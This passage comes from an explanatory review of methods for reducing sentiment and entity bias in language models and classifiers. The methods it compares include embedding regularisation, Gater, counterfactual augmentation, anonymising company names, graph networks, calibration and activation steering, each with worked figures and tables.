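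Removal must meet the strictest standard when the goal is privacy. If a hospital shares vectors instead of X-rays, or a company shares vectors of customers' messages, the harm occurs as soon as someone recovers a patient's treatment or a writer's race, whether or not the intended classifier uses that information. The test should therefore use nonlinear attackers that are given the task label, because a real attacker might use a nonlinear model and know the label.

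## What other methods reduce the bias?

Several methods other than adversarial training can reduce sentiment bias. Some train a model to treat interchangeable words alike, and others change the text before the model processes it.

### Matching the vectors of swapped words

Huang and colleagues wanted their language models to write with similar sentiment about, for example, a baker and an accountant. They trained the model to produce similar internal vectors at the two occupation words. What the model writes next depends on these vectors, so similar vectors should lead to similar text. Comparing the sentiment of the text itself would have taken far too much computing, because the model would have had to generate many continuations for both words at every training step.

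Suppose a training text contains "My friend is a baker". The method replaces "baker" with another occupation and runs both versions through the model up to that word. Let h be the average of the vectors from the last two layers for the original, and h̃ the same average for the swapped version. The first of their two losses, embedding regularisation, is

L_fair = 1 − cos(h, h̃),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. It penalises every difference between them, including the harmless one that bakers work with flour and accountants with tax returns.

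The second loss, sentiment regularisation, is more selective. It passes both vectors through a small sentiment classifier f and compares the results:

L_fair = 1 − cos(f(h), f(h̃)).

If f kept only the sentiment in a vector, the model could still write about bread in one case and tax in the other.

Training takes three steps. The researchers first train a language model in the usual way. They then train f on that model's vectors, with labels from Google's sentiment service. For this they used only sentences with strongly positive or negative scores, about 29 million from news and 370,000 from Wikipedia, because f worked better without neutral ones. In the third step they leave f fixed and continue training the language model on texts that contain any of the listed countries, occupations or names. The loss is now

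L = L_LM + λ·L_fair,

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word and λ sets the weight on fairness.

Both methods improved the Wasserstein-based fairness scores, usually more with a larger λ. The scores also improved when BERT or a simple count of opinion words replaced Google's service as the sentiment measure. Google's service had supplied the training labels, so an improvement under that measure alone might have meant only that the model had adapted to the service.

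### What the generated text loses

The table gives the results for occupations in the model trained on news. A continuation counts as relevant if its cosine similarity to the prompt, computed by a separate program, is above 0.4.

| Version | Perplexity | Relevant continuations (%) | Continuations that mention the occupation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 17.9 | 17.9 | 9.9 |
| Embedding, λ = 1 | 17.6 | 12.8 | 5.6 |
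| Embedding, λ = 10 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Embedding, λ = 100 | 18.5 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Sentiment, λ = 10 | 17.6 | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| Sentiment, λ = 100 | 17.7 | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| Sentiment, λ = 1000 | 17.9 | 8.4 | 2.4 |

Checking only perplexity would miss the drop in relevance. Perplexity hardly changed, while the share of relevant continuations fell from 17.9% to between 5.9% and 14.5%. Even on articles that contain the listed occupations, perplexity stayed between 17.6 and 18.5. This is probably because perplexity averages over every word of an article, and a model can predict most of those words without information about anyone's occupation.

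The side effects of regularisation vary with the terms. For countries, the mildest sentiment regularisation lowered relevance only from 33.9% to 33.7%. For first names in the model trained on Wikipedia, the strongest embedding regularisation cut the share of continuations that mention the name from 53.5% to 0.2%.

That last model had nearly stopped using the name, and ignoring the name improves the fairness scores. If a model ignores the occupation in the prompt, its continuations for any two occupations, such as "baker" and "accountant", come from the same distribution, so the distance between the two sets of sentiment scores is zero apart from chance. Huang and colleagues demonstrate the extreme case with embedding regularisation at λ = 1000. Their model continued a text about a new job as a sheriff, and the same text about a designer, with the same meaningless phrase about "a hiring and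 replication at the SureStart". Only 1.1% of its continuations mentioned the occupation.

At a similar level of fairness, sentiment regularisation kept more of the text relevant than embedding regularisation did. In a small test with human raters, it reduced the sentiment gap between designers and accountants from 0.333 to 0.056, though this could be chance with only 50 texts for each prompt. The gap between Libya and Iceland fell by about half, from 0.291 to 0.155. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from text that had drifted off the subject. In one published example, a regularised model continues "You are a designer, and you" by recommending a lakeside resort.

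Huang and colleagues kept the test prompts out of the training data, but they trained and tested on the same countries, occupations and names. Their results therefore don't show whether bias also fell for those not on their lists, such as Norway or plumbers.

### Noise in the classifier

*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Sentiment Classification via Adaptive Gumbel Attack* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Gater, a classification method placed on top of a model such as BERT. It uses noise during training to make the classifier depend less on the sentiment of names and other entities.

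Gater's classifier trains alongside up to seven "experts", each consisting of two small networks. The base network learns to imitate the language model's ordinary vectors, bias included. The attack network is supposed to produce vectors without the bias. If b and a are their outputs, b − a stands for the bias, and Gater subtracts it from the classifier's own vector v:

v′ = v − b + a.

Nobody has examples of unbiased vectors to train the attack network on, so Tian, Chen and colleagues construct some with Gumbel noise. They draw a random number ε between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of a vector and add

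−log(−log ε)

to that coordinate. A softmax then turns the coordinates into positive numbers that add up to 1. The attack network learns to share as much information as possible with these noisy vectors and as little as possible with a contrasting set. Half of the contrasting set consists of shuffled noisy vectors, and for the other half the researchers subtract the noise instead of adding it.

This step assumes that adding the random numbers removes the pleasant associations of "music" and that subtracting them makes the associations stronger. The paper gives no reason to expect either effect, since the random numbers have nothing to do with sentiment.

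Gater adapts the number of experts to the data. It starts training with one expert and, after each pass through the examples, adds another if the classifier's average confidence (the probability it gives its chosen label) is at or below a threshold. After training, the classifier works without the experts.

### Does the noise preserve meaning?

Tian, Chen and colleagues write that Gumbel noise keeps the meaning of a text intact, and they cite the Gumbel-max trick as proof. The trick is a result about random choice. If someone adds Gumbel noise to a list of scores and picks the largest, each item wins with exactly its softmax probability. For two coordinates with values 2 and 1, the first stays larger with probability

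e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73.

In the other 27% of cases, the noise reverses their order. The theorem describes how often this happens, but it doesn't imply that a vector still represents the same review afterwards.

The softmax distorts the vector further. For the first expert, the method divides the noisy values by 0.1 before taking exponentials. Two coordinates that differ by 1 then have a ratio of about 22,000 to 1, so a few coordinates can hold nearly the whole total. The paper doesn't test whether the altered vectors keep their meaning, and stable accuracy doesn't show that they do, because the final classifier never uses the noisy vectors. A probe could have shown whether the subject of a review is as easy to recover after the change as before.

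The printed update rule also conflicts with the explanation beside it. With W for the classifier's weights, B and A for the weights of an expert's base and attack networks, and γ for the learning rate, the rule for one expert is

W_new = W − γ·∇L + μ·γ·(B − A).

The first two terms are ordinary gradient descent. μ is +1 if the classifier is more confident with v′ than with v, and −1 if it is less confident. According to the paper, +1 means the expert has succeeded in removing bias, so the classifier should move closer to the expert.

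Suppose one weight is 0.8 in the base network and 0.2 in the attack network, and γ is 0.1. When the expert succeeds, the last term adds 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06, which pushes the classifier towards the biased network. When the expert fails, the term pushes it towards the unbiased one. Both are the opposite of what the explanation requires. The program may use A − B, in which case the error is only in the printed equation, but anyone who implements the method from the paper would have to choose between following the equation and following the explanation.

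A classifier's confidence is a doubtful measure of whether a method has reduced the bias. A classifier that relies on the pleasant associations of "music" may be very confident that "There's candlelight and music" is positive, and removing the bias should lower that confidence.

### What Gater improves

Tian, Chen and colleagues tested Gater with four language models on seven datasets. Accuracy gains ranged from 0.0 to 2.0 points and were 0.4 points or less in 24 of the 28 combinations. The largest gain was for BERT on aspect-level reviews, where accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.1%, but RoBERTa gained only 0.2 points on the same data.

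Four general debiasing methods, most of them developed for social biases such as gender, lowered BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences of SST-2 by 0.9 to 3.4 points, while Gater raised it by 0.3 points. The paper doesn't state whether the researchers reran those methods on the same large version of BERT. This weakens the comparison, because scores copied from experiments with a smaller BERT would exaggerate the losses.

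Accuracy on these datasets is also weak evidence about sentiment bias, because four of the seven have only positive and negative labels. The Sentiment Shift Test, applied to 400 entities from each dataset, gives more direct evidence. With Gater, the scores were closer to zero for all four language models. This suggests that the classifiers react less strongly to an entity, at least when the test repeats the entity ten times at the end of a review.

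The paper also infers that bias is more severe in datasets with five labels, because Gater needed five or six experts on those and two or three on datasets with two labels. But ratings on a five-star scale are harder to predict than positive or negative labels. This lowers a classifier's confidence, which would lead Gater to add experts regardless of bias.

### Masking and swapping names

A simpler method, counterfactual data augmentation, aims to keep the model from connecting particular words, such as names, with a label. It adds copies of the training examples with those words swapped and the labels unchanged. Suppose "music" appears in 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, and "traffic" in 20 positive and 80 negative ones. With the swapped copies added, each word appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so neither helps predict the label.

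Augmentation removes the reward for using the shortcut, but the model may keep the associations it learned in pre-training. It also requires pairs of words that can be swapped without making the label wrong. Replacing "bread" with "mould" in a neutral sentence and keeping the neutral label would teach the model something false. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kaiji Lu and others, who found that augmentation reduced gender bias related to occupations and preserved a model's performance much better than correcting its word vectors. But Tokpo and colleagues found that extra pre-training on swapped text barely changed how BERT responded to a swap of gendered words.

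Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, compared several ways of handling names in the same experiment. The task was relation extraction, in which a model identifies how two named things are connected. A biased model reads "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and answers "founder", when the sentence only makes Gates a visitor. The researchers describe the ideal correction with a formula from causal inference:

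P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_E P(Y | X, E)·P(E).

Here Y is the label, X is the text and E is the name. The formula averages the model's prediction over all possible names, weighted by how common each one is, so the result no longer depends on which name the text contains. For example, a sentiment classifier might give a sentence a 70% probability of being positive with one company's name and 40% with each of two others. If the three names are equally common, the corrected probability is 50%.

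Running every text with every name would be slow, so Wang, Mo and colleagues approximate the average inside the model. For each piece of a name, they find the three input vectors nearest to its own. During training they replace the original vector with a random point in the region between it and these neighbours, and after training they always use the region's centre. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores on ordinary test sentences and on a version with replaced names, where remembered facts are less useful.

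| Training method | Ordinary names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| Mask the names | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Substitute random names of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 |
| Subtract the prediction from the names alone | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| Blend with similar names | 70.8 | 68.0 |

Masking closed the gap between the two tests mainly by making the model worse on ordinary names. Blending gave the best result on replaced names, with almost no loss in performance on ordinary ones.

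The method may work less well for sentiment. It keeps what a name has in common with its neighbours and blurs what is specific to it, which is useful when the unwanted information is a particular fact, such as who founded Microsoft. But the nearest neighbours of "music" probably include "songs" and "melody", which are just as pleasant, and those of a disliked politician may be other disliked politicians. The centre of the region would then have much the same sentiment as the original. Random substitution avoids this problem because its replacements need only be of the same type.

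For a trained classifier, the easiest version is to change the names in the text. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced politicians' names with fictional ones, which made the labels more consistent without lowering accuracy in most cases. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) instead swaps real names between texts, so that a model can't link a document to events it has memorized. A single swap would be a poor remedy for sentiment bias because it replaces one company's reputation with another's. Averaging the results of several swaps would come closer to the formula.

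### Company news without the company

Financial researchers have tested anonymising text to keep a model's knowledge of later events out of its ratings. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. They used about 129,000 headlines collected from the web and 182,000 from Thomson Reuters, then repeated the test with the company's name and best-known products replaced by "Blahblahblah".

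One headline announced that Pfizer would buy Allergan for 160 billion dollars. GPT-3.5 classified it as bad news for Allergan when the headline included the company's name, but as good news when the name was removed. Allergan's shares rose 6%. The deal collapsed months later, which the model may have learned from its training data.

Glasserman and Lin then simulated buying shares after good news and selling them short after bad news. The table gives average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent), before trading costs.

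| Headlines and period | Original | Anonymised | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, during GPT-3.5's training period | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, during the training period | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web, after the training period | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the training period | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

During the training period, knowledge of what came next should have favoured the original headlines. The anonymised ones did better, so Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge about the companies interfered with GPT-3.5's reading of the news, and that this did more harm than foreknowledge did good. They call the interference a distraction effect. It overlaps with sentiment bias, and it seemed strongest for large companies, about which the model had presumably read most. (Their text gives the second difference as 4.37 points,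 but that is the difference between the standard deviations. The means differ by 3.10.)

Profit is an indirect measure of whether a model understood a headline. On the web headlines from the training period, the anonymised version predicted the wrong direction in 39% of cases, compared with 18% for the original. The anonymised version still earned more, partly because some of the original's mistakes were very expensive. On the Thomson Reuters headlines, anonymising reduced the error rate from 16% to 13%.

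### What anonymising removes

A name can also help a model understand the text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a firm that lays off 10,000 people. This suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but may be a sign of disciplined spending at a profitable technology company. The two announcements become identical once a program replaces the name and the number.

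Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini estimate the risk of a credit downgrade using original and anonymised transcripts of 2,488 earnings calls. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes. The estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than those from the anonymised ones. Adding the anonymised estimates to a statistical model that already included the original ones did not significantly improve the predictions.

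They also asked the model to quote the passages behind its assessments. About 59% of the lost accuracy came from cases where it cited the same passage in both versions but judged the risk differently. The judgement made with the full context was more accurate, although a counterfactual test would count such a change as a sign of bias. The anonymising software also removed figures, dates and places, so the company name wasn't the only cause. Keeping the numbers, or keeping the names of companies and people, preserved the most information.

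This difference in what the researchers removed may help explain why their results on headlines differ from those of Glasserman and Lin. Across 52,716 headlines, Wu and colleagues found that sentiment scores from the original and anonymised text predicted returns almost equally well when used separately. When both scores were used together, the original had more than twice the weight (0.315 against 0.135). Names, numbers and other such items make up 38% of the words in these headlines, so replacing all of them leaves little text from which to judge sentiment. The two studies also used different models.

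Anonymising is therefore easier to justify for identifying the feeling a text expresses than for predicting what will happen to the company. An investor wants the model to use the information that the retailer is struggling, but a researcher measuring the tone of press coverage does not want it to affect the score.

Removing the name doesn't always hide the company, either. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, stock symbols, people, dates and price movements from news about large American companies, then asked models to pick the right company from four in the same sector. Three commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with a baseline of 28%. Laya, an openly available model, did so in 32%. A commercial model could therefore apply a company's reputation to a text that never names it, although the experiment didn't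 measure whether this changed the models' judgements. Masking will probably protect less against this bias as models get better at recognising companies from context.

### Emotion scores without the words

In *Bias Free Sentiment Analysis*, Plisiecki (2024) goes further and hides every word from the network that makes the final prediction. Plisiecki had helped build the Polish emotion model whose ratings of politicians differed by party, and designed the new method to stop a classifier from learning its annotators' opinions.

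The method has three stages. First, a Transformer trained on ratings of single words gives each word an emotion score. A parser then turns each sentence into a graph, with words as points and grammatical relations as lines between them. Finally, a small neural network passes the scores along the lines and combines them into a rating for the whole text. This network receives each word's score, part of speech and grammatical relations, but not the word itself, so it can't learn that posts about a certain politician tend to be angry.

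The graph network is less accurate than a Transformer but more accurate than a word list. It scored 0.62 at rating how positive or negative English sentences are, compared with 0.75 for RoBERTa and 0.46 for VADER (higher is better). On the Polish political posts, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.88 for the Transformer and 0.57 for a word list. In a test of six emotions in Reddit comments, its average accuracy was only 5.7 points below RoBERTa's, but its recall was 21 points lower, meaning it found far fewer of the comments that expressed a given emotion.

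It also relies on crude rules of thumb. It rated "I am happy, and tall" at 0.69 and "I am happy, and not tall" at 0.43, the same score as "I am not happy". The word "not" lowered the score even though it negated "tall" rather than "happy".

Plisiecki repeated the test with Polish politicians. In the original Transformer, party and gender explained 52% to 67% of the variation in ratings, depending on whether the names appeared alone or in sentences. In the graph network they explained 8% to 14%, which was not significant. With only 22 politicians, a test could easily miss a remaining bias, so Plisiecki also tested the reduction directly and estimated that the bias had shrunk by 78%, a statistically significant result.

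The ratings still differed from one politician to the next, but no longer along party lines. The published figures imply that the ratings of the names alone had a standard deviation of about 6.1 points on the 100-point scale, slightly more than the Transformer's 5.1. In neutral sentences, the standard deviation fell from about 6.6 to 2.6. The remaining differences must come largely from the first stage, where a Transformer scores each word and can bring in associations from its training.

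The same weakness affects common words. For "There's candlelight and music", the final network receives pleasant scores for both nouns, the same prior polarities that caused the original mistake. It could learn to give nouns less weight than adjectives, but it would apply that rule to "mould" as well as "music". Plisiecki acknowledges the risk of word-level bias and recommends checking the scores and equalising them where necessary. This is practical for a short list of politicians or nationalities, but much less practical for a whole vocabulary.

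### Instructions in the prompt

People who can only prompt a model can still reword the question. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with texts that contradicted what the model had learned in training. In one prompt, they added "in the given context" to the question. In another, they attributed the text to a narrator called Bob and asked for Bob's opinion. Compared with a plain prompt, the narrator version raised reading comprehension accuracy by 18.7 to 21.5 points, but raised the F1 score on relation extraction by only 0.6 to 4.7 points.

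Their own method replaces each name with a placeholder and defines it by example. The user first asks the model for two similar names, then writes a definition such as "Assume [ENTITY] can be any of Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos". On reading comprehension without extra instructions, this beat the best of the other prompts by 20.5 points. With placeholders but no definitions, GPT-3.5 stopped relying on memorized facts, but its F1 score on relation extraction dropped from 71.8 to 37.9.

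These tasks have factual answers, so the gains may not carry over to sentiment. The narrator prompt is still a promising template for a sentiment test, because it makes the question about what a particular writer thinks. Simply telling a model to disregard prior knowledge has worked less well. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* cites an experiment by Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa in which telling a model to use only information available up to a certain date did not completely stop it from using later knowledge.

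### Calibration against an empty input

Calibration corrects the model's probabilities after it has answered. The user gives the model the same prompt with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and treats any preference in the answer as a lean that the text can't justify. The corrected probability of each label l is

p′(l) ∝ p(l) / p₀(l),

where p is the probability for the real text and p₀ the probability for the empty one.

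Suppose the empty input gets 50% positive, 20% neutral and 30% negative, and the candlelight sentence gets 45%, 35% and 20%. Dividing the sentence's scores by the empty input's and rescaling gives 27% positive, 53% neutral and 20% negative, so the label changes from positive to neutral.

Calibration divides the model's probabilities by the same numbers for every text. If the model gives a sentence a higher probability of being positive with one company's name than with another's, the ratio between the two versions' odds does not change. Calibration can therefore remove a general lean towards "positive", but not a bias towards one name over another.

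The user could correct for the name's effect by calibrating against an input that contains only the name. A similar method in the table above subtracts the prediction from the names alone. It slightly lowered RoBERTa's score on replaced names, from 62.3 to 61.2, although Wang, Mo and colleagues note that they had tuned the method's strength on ordinary names. A name also tends to have less influence when the rest of the sentence is informative, as with the Polish politicians, so subtracting the full effect it has in isolation would overcorrect the sentences that express the clearest feelings.

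### Steering open models

When the weights are open, a user can alter a model's vectors while it runs, without retraining it. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) applies this to GPT-2 large. It trains probes on every layer to find where biased and neutral sentences are easiest to tell apart, then computes a steering vector at such a layer:

s = (mean vector of neutral sentences) − (mean vector of biased sentences).

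During generation, the method replaces each vector h at that layer with h + α·s, where α sets the strength.

For sentiment bias, this has a limitation similar to that of calibration. If h₁ and h₂ are the vectors for the same sentence with two different names, then

(h₁ + α·s) − (h₂ + α·s) = h₁ − h₂.

Steering adds the same vector to the activations for two names, so the difference between them stays the same at that layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so the difference in the output may still change, but it won't necessarily shrink. Linear erasure methods such as LEACE reduce such differences because what they subtract depends on the activation. Steering could have a similar effect if it used a different strength for each name, but that would require measuring every name first.

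*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies steering to newer models and to sentiment labels. It covers six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, including Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers derive a dialect direction from 7,000 pairs of sentences, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and use another 2,000 pairs to test whether a model gives both versions the same sentiment label. They vary the steering strength on a separate set of 1,000 pairs to study how bias reduction trades off against the model's language ability. Pairs of sentences that differ only in a name would allow the same experiment for companies or politicians.

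### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in the access they require and in the kind of bias researchers have tested them on. The table includes SARL, the adversarial method based on a sentiment lexicon.

| Method | Access needed | What it costs | Evidence on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | Weights, labelled aspect terms and a lexicon | An extra network in training | Fewer labels that wrongly match a word's prior polarity, on some datasets |
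| Matching vectors of swapped words | Weights, training text and a list of terms | Less relevant text | More even sentiment in text about the listed countries, occupations and names |
| Gater | Weights and labelled examples | Several extra networks in training | Weaker reactions to repeated entities |
| Counterfactual augmentation | Training data and the ability to train | Work to find valid swaps | Less gender bias related to occupations |
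| Fictional names | The input text only | Knowledge about the person | More consistent sentiment labels for politicians |
| Anonymised company news | The input text only | Context that helps to interpret the news | Mixed results, measured by share returns |
| Blending with similar names | Weights, or a prompt for the version with placeholders | Little accuracy on ordinary names | Less reliance on remembered facts; not a test of sentiment |
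| Graph network | Labelled texts, a parser and a word-scoring model | Accuracy, especially with negation | Smaller party differences in ratings of Polish politicians |
| Calibration with an empty input | Label probabilities | Any lean that was justified | Corrects a general lean, not differences between names |
| Steering | Weights while the model runs | Language ability, if too strong | Tests cover biased sentences and dialects, not names |

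Changing the text is a sensible first choice for reducing bias from names in a sentiment classifier. It works with any model and requires few resources, and the experiment with fictional politicians tested it directly. It is better suited to texts whose wording alone determines the sentiment than to those where the reader needs to know who is involved.

Common words are harder to replace. A user could turn "There's candlelight and music" into "There's candlelight and [ITEM]", but the same rule would also remove "mould" from a complaint about bread, where the word conveys the sentiment. SARL and Gater leave the word in place and try to change how the classifier uses it. Both require training, and neither paper reports a counterfactual test with swapped words.
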